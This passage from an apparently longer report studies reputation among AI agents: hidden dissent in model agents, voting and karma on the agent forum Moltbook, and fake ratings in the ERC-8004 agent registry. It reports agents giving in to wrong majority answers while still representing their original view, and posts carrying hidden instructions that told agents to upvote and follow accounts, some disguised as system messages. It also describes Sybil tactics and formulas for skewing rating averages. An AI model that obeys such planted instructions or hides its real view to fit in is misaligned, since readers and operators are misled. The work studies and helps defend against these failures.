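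The opponents also underestimated how many others shared their view. After the discussion, GPT-4o-mini agents estimated private opposition at 66 per cent on average and GPT-4o agents at 49 per cent, when the true figure was 80 per cent. The discussion had misled them, as a thread without its downvoted comments would mislead a newcomer.

### What a model still represents after giving in

An agent asked for its private view may still answer to fit in, so Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the model's internals instead. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The model first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers had all given a wrong answer, such as Rome.

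When the model switched its answer, the researchers checked its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the premise behind its original answer. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model is close to producing at a given layer. They counted how often the original premise, Spain in this example, was among the top 100 words, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the premise was no easier to detect than the unrelated entity. They repeated the test with the model's own first answer hidden.

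| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer visible | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the original premise clearly. Llama did so only when its first answer was hidden. In the two Qwen models, the premise could still influence the answer. When the researchers strengthened it inside agents that had given in, the original answer became the most likely one again in up to 41 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 19 per cent for the larger. Strengthening an unrelated premise did this in 8 and 9 per cent of cases, respectively. Strengthening the original premise had no effect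 in Gemma or Llama.

A model can represent a premise without believing it. The question itself makes the model represent Spain, whatever answer it gives. A low score doesn't prove that an agent has changed its mind either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed, almost all obeyed. The score fell to 0.25 for the smaller Qwen model and to nearly zero for the others, though the agents had heard no argument that might have persuaded them.

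### Hidden dissent and abandoned dissent

A platform can recover an unspoken objection by asking each agent privately, as long as the agent that kept quiet still disagrees. If that agent has adopted the majority's view, it will give that view in private too, and the platform would have needed to record the agent's opinion before the agent saw the thread.

The agents in YS's study still held the dissenting views they hid, because their private beliefs stayed in their prompts throughout. When Huang and colleagues questioned agents in private, they found that the agents had often given up their dissent without saying so. A secret ballot of those agents would have revealed less disagreement than their discussion suggested.

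A majority can still silence dissent in a secret ballot if the question includes the vote count. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, an agent that sees a majority against it tends to join that majority, even though no other agent is watching. Asked without seeing the other agents' votes, the same agent would return to the underlying model's own leaning. However, leaving out the whole discussion thread would also remove any good evidence in it. Asking agents before and after the discussion, both times without showing the votes, would show how many had changed their minds.

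Letting an agent see its own first answer may also help, but only with some models. In Ni and Zou's test, it cut the share of agents that gave in from 89 to 8 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, but made Llama give in more often. Reading activations is less practical because a platform can't look inside agents that run on other companies' servers. When Ni and Zou let agents debate freely, votes based on activations were also generally no more accurate than the agents' stated answers.

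Publishing privately collected opinions may not be enough to bring dissent into the open. YS replaced the agent that voiced concerns with one that said it had run an anonymous poll and found 80 per cent opposed. Cascades of dissent fell from 48 to 25 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o but rose from 9 to 36 per cent for Llama. They were more common when the agent instead said it had spoken privately with several others who shared its concerns, occurring in 64 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for Llama. Kimi never produced a cascade. A poll run by the platform might be more convincing, since the agents in the study had only one participant's word that a poll had taken place.

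## Votes and karma on Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a public forum modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. Unlike Microsoft's platform, where a team of researchers provoked about a hundred agents, Moltbook has had well over 100,000 active agents and no experimenter, so its records show how voting works on an open network. Its agents rarely vote on comments and almost never downvote, and the largest early vote totals cannot have come from independent voters.

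### How the site grew and how agents join

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Three days later it listed about 1.5 million registered agents, according to *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026). A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that the homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million agents, but *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) found only 175,886 that had posted by 14 April.

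Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. Gautam and colleagues saw no change in posting around that date, and volume in March and April was typically about 20,000 posts a day. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, covers more than 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents.

An agent joins by sending the site a single request and then uses a key, which works like a password, to post and vote. A person can confirm ownership of the agent by email and with a post on X. Since February, the site has also tested agents that want to post. According to an agent checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the test is an arithmetic problem in garbled text with a five-minute limit, and ten failures lead to suspension. *When Agents Talk*, by the security researchers at 10a Labs (2026),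 points out that the test doesn't keep people out, because a person can solve the problem by hand or with a language model.

### Few upvotes and almost no downvotes

The most detailed study of voting on Moltbook is by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected the site's posts and comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
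| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Downvotes made up 0.6 per cent of votes on Moltbook posts and 0.1 per cent of votes on comments, compared with a typical 10 to 20 per cent of all votes on Reddit. Readers therefore learned almost nothing from the votes about which replies other agents found useful or wrong.

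Votes on posts were more common, but they were only weakly related to a post's length, the main content feature that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured. The correlation between word count and upvotes was 0.063, so length accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in upvotes. The number of comments was more strongly correlated with upvotes, at 0.317, and accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation. The researchers suspect that early upvotes raise a post in the feed, which brings more readers who then comment and vote. The correlation can't establish this, since an interesting topic or a well-known author could attract both comments and votes.

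Length is also a poor measure of quality. A better test would compare votes with human ratings of the same posts, but the closest available check uses automatic labels for toxic, manipulative and malicious content. The ten authors who produced the most such content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1, compared with about 189 to 1 for the average author. Voters did not penalise these ten as a group, although one of them, with 99 per cent of its output labelled harmful, received 165 of the 218 downvotes.

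Some posts on Moltbook drew heavy discussion but few votes. One post with at least 25,000 comments had two upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion, unlike on human forums. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gap to the checklist that agents fetch from Moltbook. For most of the period, it included steps for reading the feed and commenting, but no step for voting.

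Researchers disagree about whether votes influenced what agents wrote next. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that feedback did not lead agents to adapt their posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents moved towards the kind of content that had received upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the typical Moltbook agent as having no lasting memory between sessions. Without such memory, an agent can't learn from how its last post did. Agents that keep notes could respond to votes differently.

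### Karma that posting cannot explain

Karma, the site's reputation score, was even more concentrated than votes. The median agent had 1 karma and the average was 29. The top account had about 235,000 karma and had written four posts. The top five held 551,000, roughly a sixth of all karma, and had written an average of ten posts each. Zerhoudi and colleagues report the Gini coefficient for karma as 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in another. Either value means that a small fraction of accounts held nearly all the karma.

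The most popular post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 7,858 upvotes. Four posts with that many would total about 31,000, so most of the leading account's karma must have come from elsewhere. The researchers conclude that such accounts did not earn their reputations by taking part.

Studies disagree about whether karma reflects an agent's standing among other agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and number of followers, while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43 and calls karma a robust indicator of trust. A few extreme accounts could explain the difference by hiding a moderate correlation among the rest. For example, one account in the site's database at the end of January had 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

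### Bulk registration

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a database that the site had left open. According to the database, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many accounts one person could register, and it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent.

Zerhoudi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about multiple accounts. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to a single agent, and infer that there were no bot farms. The results differ partly because they counted only profiles with a linked X account, while Wiz counted every registration. But one person can also open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8 per cent still had the default picture, and the median follower count was zero. They may belong to people who joined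 X only to register an agent, or to a few people who opened accounts in bulk.

Other evidence points to coordination. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 27,270 agents active in the first nine days and found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7 per cent. One family consisted of 141 accounts with numbered names, and 136 accounts together posted the same message for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. The 13.7 per cent is a loose upper estimate, because the signs included replying to one's own posts and only 20 agents showed three or more signs. In two weeks of data collected for *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments, often posting within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened.

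### Inflated vote totals

The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had a score of 730,718. That was about 73 times the peak number of agents active within 24 hours, which was 10,037 in the nine days they studied. The registered accounts had 17,000 owners, so the score could not represent 730,000 independent opinions even if every account could vote.

An agent published a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", which described an error in how Moltbook handled simultaneous votes and included working code to exploit it. The post drew 9,941 comments. It isn't known how much of the inflation came from this flaw and how much from bulk accounts.

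The site seems to have corrected the vote totals later. Zhang and colleagues used an early version of the archive that Gautam and colleagues maintain. In the version that runs to mid-April, the highest score is 8,014. The site may not have made the same correction to karma, which would explain how an account with four posts still had 235,000 karma in March.

The inflated scores undermine one of the best-known findings about the site. Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks had an average score of 309, six times the average of 51 for normal posts, and conclude that the ranking system amplifies attacks. The four highest-scoring posts, all of which they classify as social engineering, have a combined score of about 2.8 million. Even if all 15,915 attacks they detected were posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Comment counts are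 less vulnerable to fake votes and showed a smaller gap, with an average of 8.0 comments on attack posts and 3.8 on normal ones.

### Hidden requests for upvotes

Riegler and Gautam found that 506 of 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first days, or 2.6 per cent, contained instructions for any agent that read them. The most prolific author in their sample had posted 60 of these, nearly all identical, with hidden instructions to upvote the post and follow a particular account.

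10a Labs found that two accounts, probably controlled by one person, ran two campaigns on Moltbook on 31 January. The first used the slogan "Karma for Karma" and produced 5,295 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The second produced 1,884 posts containing hidden requests for upvotes and follows that were disguised as system messages. Together, the campaigns made up about 3 per cent of the posts that 10a Labs collected over 17 days.

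None of these studies measured how many agents obeyed. Riegler and Gautam call the techniques effective, but they counted only attempts. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9 per cent of responses to attacks as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive. In another 17 per cent, the agent treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. Replies don't show how many agents obeyed, because an agent can upvote a post without replying.

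The security company Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook with links to a website it controlled and recorded visits from more than 1,000 agent addresses within a week, according to The Decoder. Agents on Moltbook therefore act on what they read there. The posts that worked told a story, while crude hidden commands mostly failed, so an attacker who wanted votes would probably do better with a persuasive post than with a fake system message.

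### An open database

Wiz found an open Moltbook database that contained the keys of every registered agent. Until 1 February, anyone who found it could use those keys to post, message or vote as any agent, including those with the most karma. Wiz also edited an existing post. An attacker could have done the same to hide commands in a popular post that agents already trusted.

Wiz contacted the site's operator on the evening of 31 January, and the operator closed the last gap just over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same problem independently. Wiz doesn't report that anyone used the gaps to change votes, but it says the exposure casts doubt on all votes and karma from that period. That doubt applies particularly to Riegler and Gautam's vote figures, because their data ends on 31 January.

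### How common harmful posts were

Estimates of harmful content on Moltbook range from less than 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, mostly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | Posts with hidden instructions | 2.6% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | Posts matching known patterns of prompt injection | 0.35% |
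| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts only | 1.48% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments | 27.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Malicious posts and comments only | 7.2% |

The drop from 2.6 to 0.35 per cent suggests that hidden instructions were most common at the start, when one account could flood the site. The broader figures depend heavily on what counts as manipulative, and 10a Labs warns that its category may be too broad. Its estimate for malicious posts is more reliable than that of Zerhoudi and colleagues, because a security expert reviewed the posts that software had flagged. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled posts in their much larger collection by their similarity to ones that people had already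 classified. None of the figures measures vote manipulation separately, so its overall prevalence is unknown.

### Six changes to the agents' instructions

Moltbook's operator can change what agents do by editing the files they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions of these files from the Wayback Machine and identified six changes. They compared activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, or four days after for the last change. This is a natural experiment because the researchers did not make the changes themselves.

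| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limit of 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Actions by new agents on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
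| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist with a step to upvote and a warning against posting out of habit | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

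Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their main example is upvoting. Advice to upvote helpful posts had long been in a reference file, with little visible result. After the new checklist included an instruction to upvote every post or comment they "genuinely enjoy", the share of comments with an upvote rose by about a tenth.

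That rise is only 0.4 percentage points, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly, from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. So the data shows at most a small effect from the upvote step in its first few days. The same checklist provides better evidence that placement matters. Nothing enforced its warning not to post "just because it's been a while", yet the number of posts fell by almost half.

Some of the large changes that followed the hard limits probably had other causes. After 8 February, new agents' first-day actions other than posts fell from about 29 to 0.4, although the limit still allowed 20 comments. They averaged 3.6 posts, slightly above the supposed maximum of three. The kind of agent joining the site had probably changed. Almost three times as many new agents arrived after the limit as before it, and within days the site was receiving up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than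 10,000 comments.

The cryptocurrency rule has a similar problem. The number of cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. If the share had changed by the same amount while the community's total volume stayed constant, the number of cryptocurrency posts would have fallen by about 12 per cent.

The puzzle introduced on 25 February may have blocked much of an increase in posts that would have happened anyway. Posts and spam both rose after it was introduced, but the share of posts still waiting for verification also rose, from 29 per cent to two-thirds. If those posts stayed hidden, the number that agents could read rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

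### People behind the accounts

Votes on Moltbook are evidence of how agents behave only if agents cast them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that the site does not restrict human participation or verify that an account is autonomous. In *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company Tenable describes joining by posing as an agent. People can also write an agent's opinions into the files that define its personality, or tell it what to post. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

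Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person intervenes at irregular times. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as the agents' claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous account.

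After the database exposure, the site went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to confirm the method. The difference suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly isn't necessarily writing its posts.

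Irregular timing can also occur without human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents, which typically acted less than four minutes apart and often less than a second apart, too fast for a person. The change of schedule on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week window, could also have made agents' timing irregular. For example, an agent that posts at every check might have 20 gaps of four hours followed by 160 gaps of half an hour. Its average gap would be 53 minutes with a standard deviation of 66 minutes, a ratio of 1.24. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it followed its timer exactly.

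In the first nine days, Zhang and colleagues saw posting peak during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running many agents interactively. Over 78 days, Gautam and colleagues found that posts were spread almost evenly across the day, with each hour accounting for between 3.5 and 5.3 per cent. Direct human involvement may have been greatest in the early days, when the site was in the news and the most famous posts appeared.

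The hundreds of thousands of upvotes on early anti-human manifestos are not evidence that agents approve of them, because infiltrators could have cast those votes. Infiltrators are a much less likely explanation for the scarcity of votes on comments, since people who interfere with a forum usually add votes. But that scarcity still doesn't show what agents would do unprompted, because most followed a checklist that included commenting but didn't include voting until March.

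### Why votes did more on Microsoft's forum

On Microsoft's platform, upvotes helped a smear spread, and other agents downvoted an agent that objected. Moltbook had roughly one downvote for every 6,000 comments, so both an accuser and an objector would have been unlikely to lose karma there.

Several differences between the two networks could explain this, but comparing only two networks can't show which ones do. Microsoft's agents had dealt with one another for weeks and could lose tools over a low score. On Moltbook, 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five actions had become inactive by the end of the 40 days, so few stayed long enough for a reputation to matter. In the smear on Microsoft's platform, an attacker also asked agents to vote, while most Moltbook agents received no such request.

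Uninformative votes can still decide what agents see, and votes are so scarce that a few fake ones can raise a post above most others. More than half of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had no upvotes, so a single vote would have lifted a post above most of the others from the same hour. Only 1,174 of the 2.6 million posts in Gautam and colleagues' archive scored above 100. Someone with a little over a hundred accounts could therefore have put any post among the top 0.05 per cent, with almost no downvotes to lower its score. An author's karma was also the best predictor of whether a post drew any response, and 95.8 per cent of posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma drew at least one.

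## Ratings in a public registry of agents: the ERC-8004 case

Karma on Moltbook belongs to one site, whose operator can correct or reset it. ERC-8004 is an attempt at a reputation system without an operator, where an agent can look up an unfamiliar agent's ratings before paying it for a service. It is a technical standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). According to Singh (2026), people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the wallet company MetaMask proposed it in August 2025. It went live on 29 January 2026.

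The standard defines three registries, each a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). The identity registry gives every agent a number, an owner and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who repeats the job with their own money at stake. In the first draft, *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wanted security to rise with the value at risk, from low-risk tasks such as ordering pizza to high-risk ones such as medical diagnosis.

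Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of them, so ratings were the main evidence about an unfamiliar agent.

The study counted 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Most registrations had no usable agent behind them. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The same description of an AI trading agent appeared in the registrations of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. Agents with no listed services still received ratings. On Base, 41 per cent of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file.

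A listed service may not work either. On 30 November 2026, the data site ASPERN tried to reach 2,088 agent hosts. Of these, 613 responded, and only 279 returned a success code.

### What a feedback record contains

A feedback record holds the rated agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a value, the position of its decimal point, and up to two free-text tags describing what the value measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. The reviewer can mark a record as withdrawn, which doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

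Real records can contain very little. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a public explorer of the registry, shows an agent's rating of 80 from the day after launch. The rating has no tags, and the comment praises "the way they've standardized agent interactions" without mentioning any job. A fuller record that Quicknode (2026) displays, from Base in June, gives 82 for "accuracy" to an agent that decodes smart contracts. In describing the task, the reviewer reported reading the agent's registration and checking that it responded, but didn't mention any contract that the agent decoded.

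Registered agents seem to give each other few ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, found that most ratings come from ordinary wallets, though an agent can also operate such a wallet.

The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent. This check only compares addresses, and anyone can create a new address for free without giving a name. An owner can therefore give their own agent a good rating from a second address, after sending it a few cents for transaction fees.

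Earlier drafts were stricter. In the first, an agent had to authorise each client to rate it when accepting the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited scores to 0–100, but stated that Sybil attacks were still possible. An owner can authorise their own second address as easily as a real client. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a commenter asked the proposers to drop authorisation, arguing that it inhibited feedback without stopping Sybil accounts.

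The version that went live has neither the authorisation nor the limit. *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows the January 2026 text, stores each rating as a positive or negative number with an adjustable number of decimal places. Without authorisation, an agent can no longer block ratings from honest clients who are likely to complain, but it also loses protection against strangers who attack it with bad ratings.

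### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score. The ratings must be comparable, a few hostile inputs must not be able to move the score at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. The registry met none of these conditions. Its proposers expected outside services to filter and combine the ratings, and had not presented the raw average as a finished score.

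An average is meaningful only if its numbers measure the same thing. Reviewers use the value field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and sums of money. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. If an agent has one rating of 90 and one revenue record of $1,640, its average is 865.

A client can request the average rating under a single tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet the top quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 might be a good rating or a very bad one.

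### One rating against 1,552

The registry's summary function returns a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to become τ needs to submit one rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

Suppose an agent has four ratings of 90, which add up to 360. An attacker can bring the average down to 0 by submitting a fifth rating of −360, or raise it to 100 by submitting 140, which makes the total 500.

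A long record of good ratings offers almost no protection against a single extreme one. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. The earlier limit of 0 to 100 would have blocked this attack.

Even with that limit, an attacker could submit several top ratings. The number needed to reach τ is

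n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. But few agents have ten ratings. The average was 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one top rating to reach 90. Lowering a score is also easy, as one rating of 0 takes an agent with four ratings of 95 down to 76.

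A median would resist extreme values better than an average, because an attacker would have to supply about half the ratings to control it. But it wouldn't help when only one account has rated an agent, which was the case for 92 per cent of the 236,802 rated agents ASPERN had counted by about the start of December 2026.

### Ratings without proof of a transaction

A client that has paid for a job has some basis for rating it, but the registry doesn't require evidence of a job or a payment. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7 per cent of records on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and all of those on BSC had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task.

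Reviewers might have paid without attaching the proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the digital dollar USDC by the kind of transfer used in x402, a payment system for software agents. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The test counted payments to anyone, not only to the rated agent, so it could overcount reviewers who had paid for the service they rated. But reviewers without such a payment may have used a free service or paid in another currency, so the result doesn't prove that the other 94.9 per cent of ratings were invented.

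The few records with a payment proof look no more reliable. On Base, 92.6 per cent of them came from reviewers that the researchers flagged as Sybil accounts, the same percentage as for records without any evidence. The registry doesn't verify the proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Most of the proofs on Base did refer to real payments, though. Of 669 records with an x402 payment code, 668 referred to transfers into one shared escrow account, which holds clients' money until an agent finishes the job. The transfers themselves don't show which agent the client was paying.

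Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the reviewer paid the rated agent's own wallet before submitting the rating. This would exclude people who had never been customers and make a smear more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay the target. It would be less effective against self-promotion, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second address and get the money back. A fake rating would still cost only the fees, unless a marketplace took a share of each payment.

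### The price of a fake rating

Without such a requirement, a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, so a thousand fake ratings would cost about $55, $4.20 and $2.70 respectively.

To estimate what was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments on Base that they could trace to a particular agent. Agents with at least one such payment had received a median of $0.70 and an average of $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, but it includes all of an agent's traced payments, while an attacker would gain only the extra business that a better score brought in. They did not measure this gain or trace losses to clients, and with sums this small, the losses per agent may have been minor. But the fee for a rating doesn't rise with the value of an agent's business, so manipulation becomes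 more profitable as agents handle larger payments.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A new address needs money before it can pay a fee, and the blockchain records who sent the first payment. To find Sybil accounts, the researchers traced each reviewer's first payment back to its source and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same address. If address A funded B, and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The method also links reviewers on different blockchains if they have the same funder, and it ignores funders that are smart contracts.

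| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged feedback on agents that had other ratings too, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

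Some groups of reviewers seem unlikely to have acted independently. On BSC, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback there, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

But addresses with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. Two strangers who buy cryptocurrency from the same exchange may both receive their first payment from the exchange's wallet. That wallet is often an ordinary address, so excluding smart contracts from the analysis wouldn't filter it out. A company that covers its customers' first fees would create the same pattern. Because the method follows trails of payments, one such source could link many unrelated people.

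The method can also miss fake reviewers if an attacker funds each address from a different exchange or through a smart contract. The operator of the 80 addresses used a smart contract, and the researchers found that group by tracing who had triggered the contract, a step beyond the common-funder rule.

Linked accounts aren't always dishonest. A monitoring service might use many addresses to test agents and post the results automatically. On BSC, flagged feedback lowered the scores of agents that had other ratings, which is odd for self-promotion but could come from automated testing or attempts to harm competitors. There is no list of known fake reviewers to test the method against, so its error rate is unknown, and the true share of fakes could be lower or higher than the share in the table.

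### Selective on Ethereum, indiscriminate on Base

On Ethereum, flagged reviewers concentrated on agents that a client might hire. They rated 81 per cent of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, compared with 38 per cent of those with a valid file but no service and 9 per cent of those with no link to a file. Among agents with a service that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 15.9 points.

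On Base, flagged reviewers had rated between 94 and 98.5 per cent of the rated agents in every category. The share was highest among agents with no link to a file. The median effect on agents with a service was zero.

Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers on Ethereum deliberately promote valuable agents, while automated programs on Base work through the whole registry. Fees may partly explain the difference. At the median fee, rating every registered agent once would cost about $1,780 on Ethereum but only $138 on Base, so on Ethereum it makes sense to pay to rate only agents that have something to sell.

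The study did not test these explanations, and the Ethereum result is based on 253 rated agents with a service. Some of the flagged ratings could also be genuine, because agents with a service are the most likely to have customers, and the method will flag those customers' ratings if a marketplace funds their wallets. On Base, it is unclear what anyone gains by rating an agent with no file, since a client would have no way to find its services.

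### Repairs and the proposers' response

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the contract in the next version of the standard enforce a unit and a range for each tag, and replace the average with a median or an average that excludes extreme values. They would also limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Feedback would have to refer to a verifiable interaction or at least carry a label showing whether it does. Reviewers might also put down a deposit, which they would lose if a dispute went against them.

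The researchers would counter Sybil accounts by capping the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder and extending the ban on self-rating to addresses that share the owner's funder. This would carry over the errors of their detection method, so all the customers of a large exchange might share one reviewer's influence. The researchers have not built or tested any of the repairs. Some projects have already made similar changes on their own. One modified copy of the registry limits values to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the average and calculates its own score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much money agents can lose to untrusted sellers.

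The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, but they don't report whether the proposers accepted the recommendations. The proposers have said publicly that others should filter the ratings. The live summary function requires a client to name the reviewers to include because, as *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* explains, unfiltered results are open to Sybil spam. But the registry also lists everyone who has rated an agent, and a program can pass that whole list to the function to get the unfiltered average.

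According to the website RNWY, Davide Crapis, one of the standard's proposers, suggested on a podcast in February 2026 that independent monitoring services called watchtowers could evaluate agents. Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to judge reviewers did not yet exist.

Two later proposals add to the standard without changing how it stores ratings. One of them, ERC-8294, a draft from June 2026, would let a client have several validators check an agent's work and specify how many separate operators must run them (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*). Counting operators instead of addresses is a defence against Sybil accounts, but the draft applies it to validation, not to client ratings.

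*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different blockchains so that clients could see its combined reputation. However, for 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores. They warn that combining reputations before fixing the ratings would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

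The number of ratings has kept growing. By about the start of December 2026, ASPERN had counted 911,582, and ten addresses had written 34 per cent of them.

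## False reports as a weapon: the norm enforcement experiments

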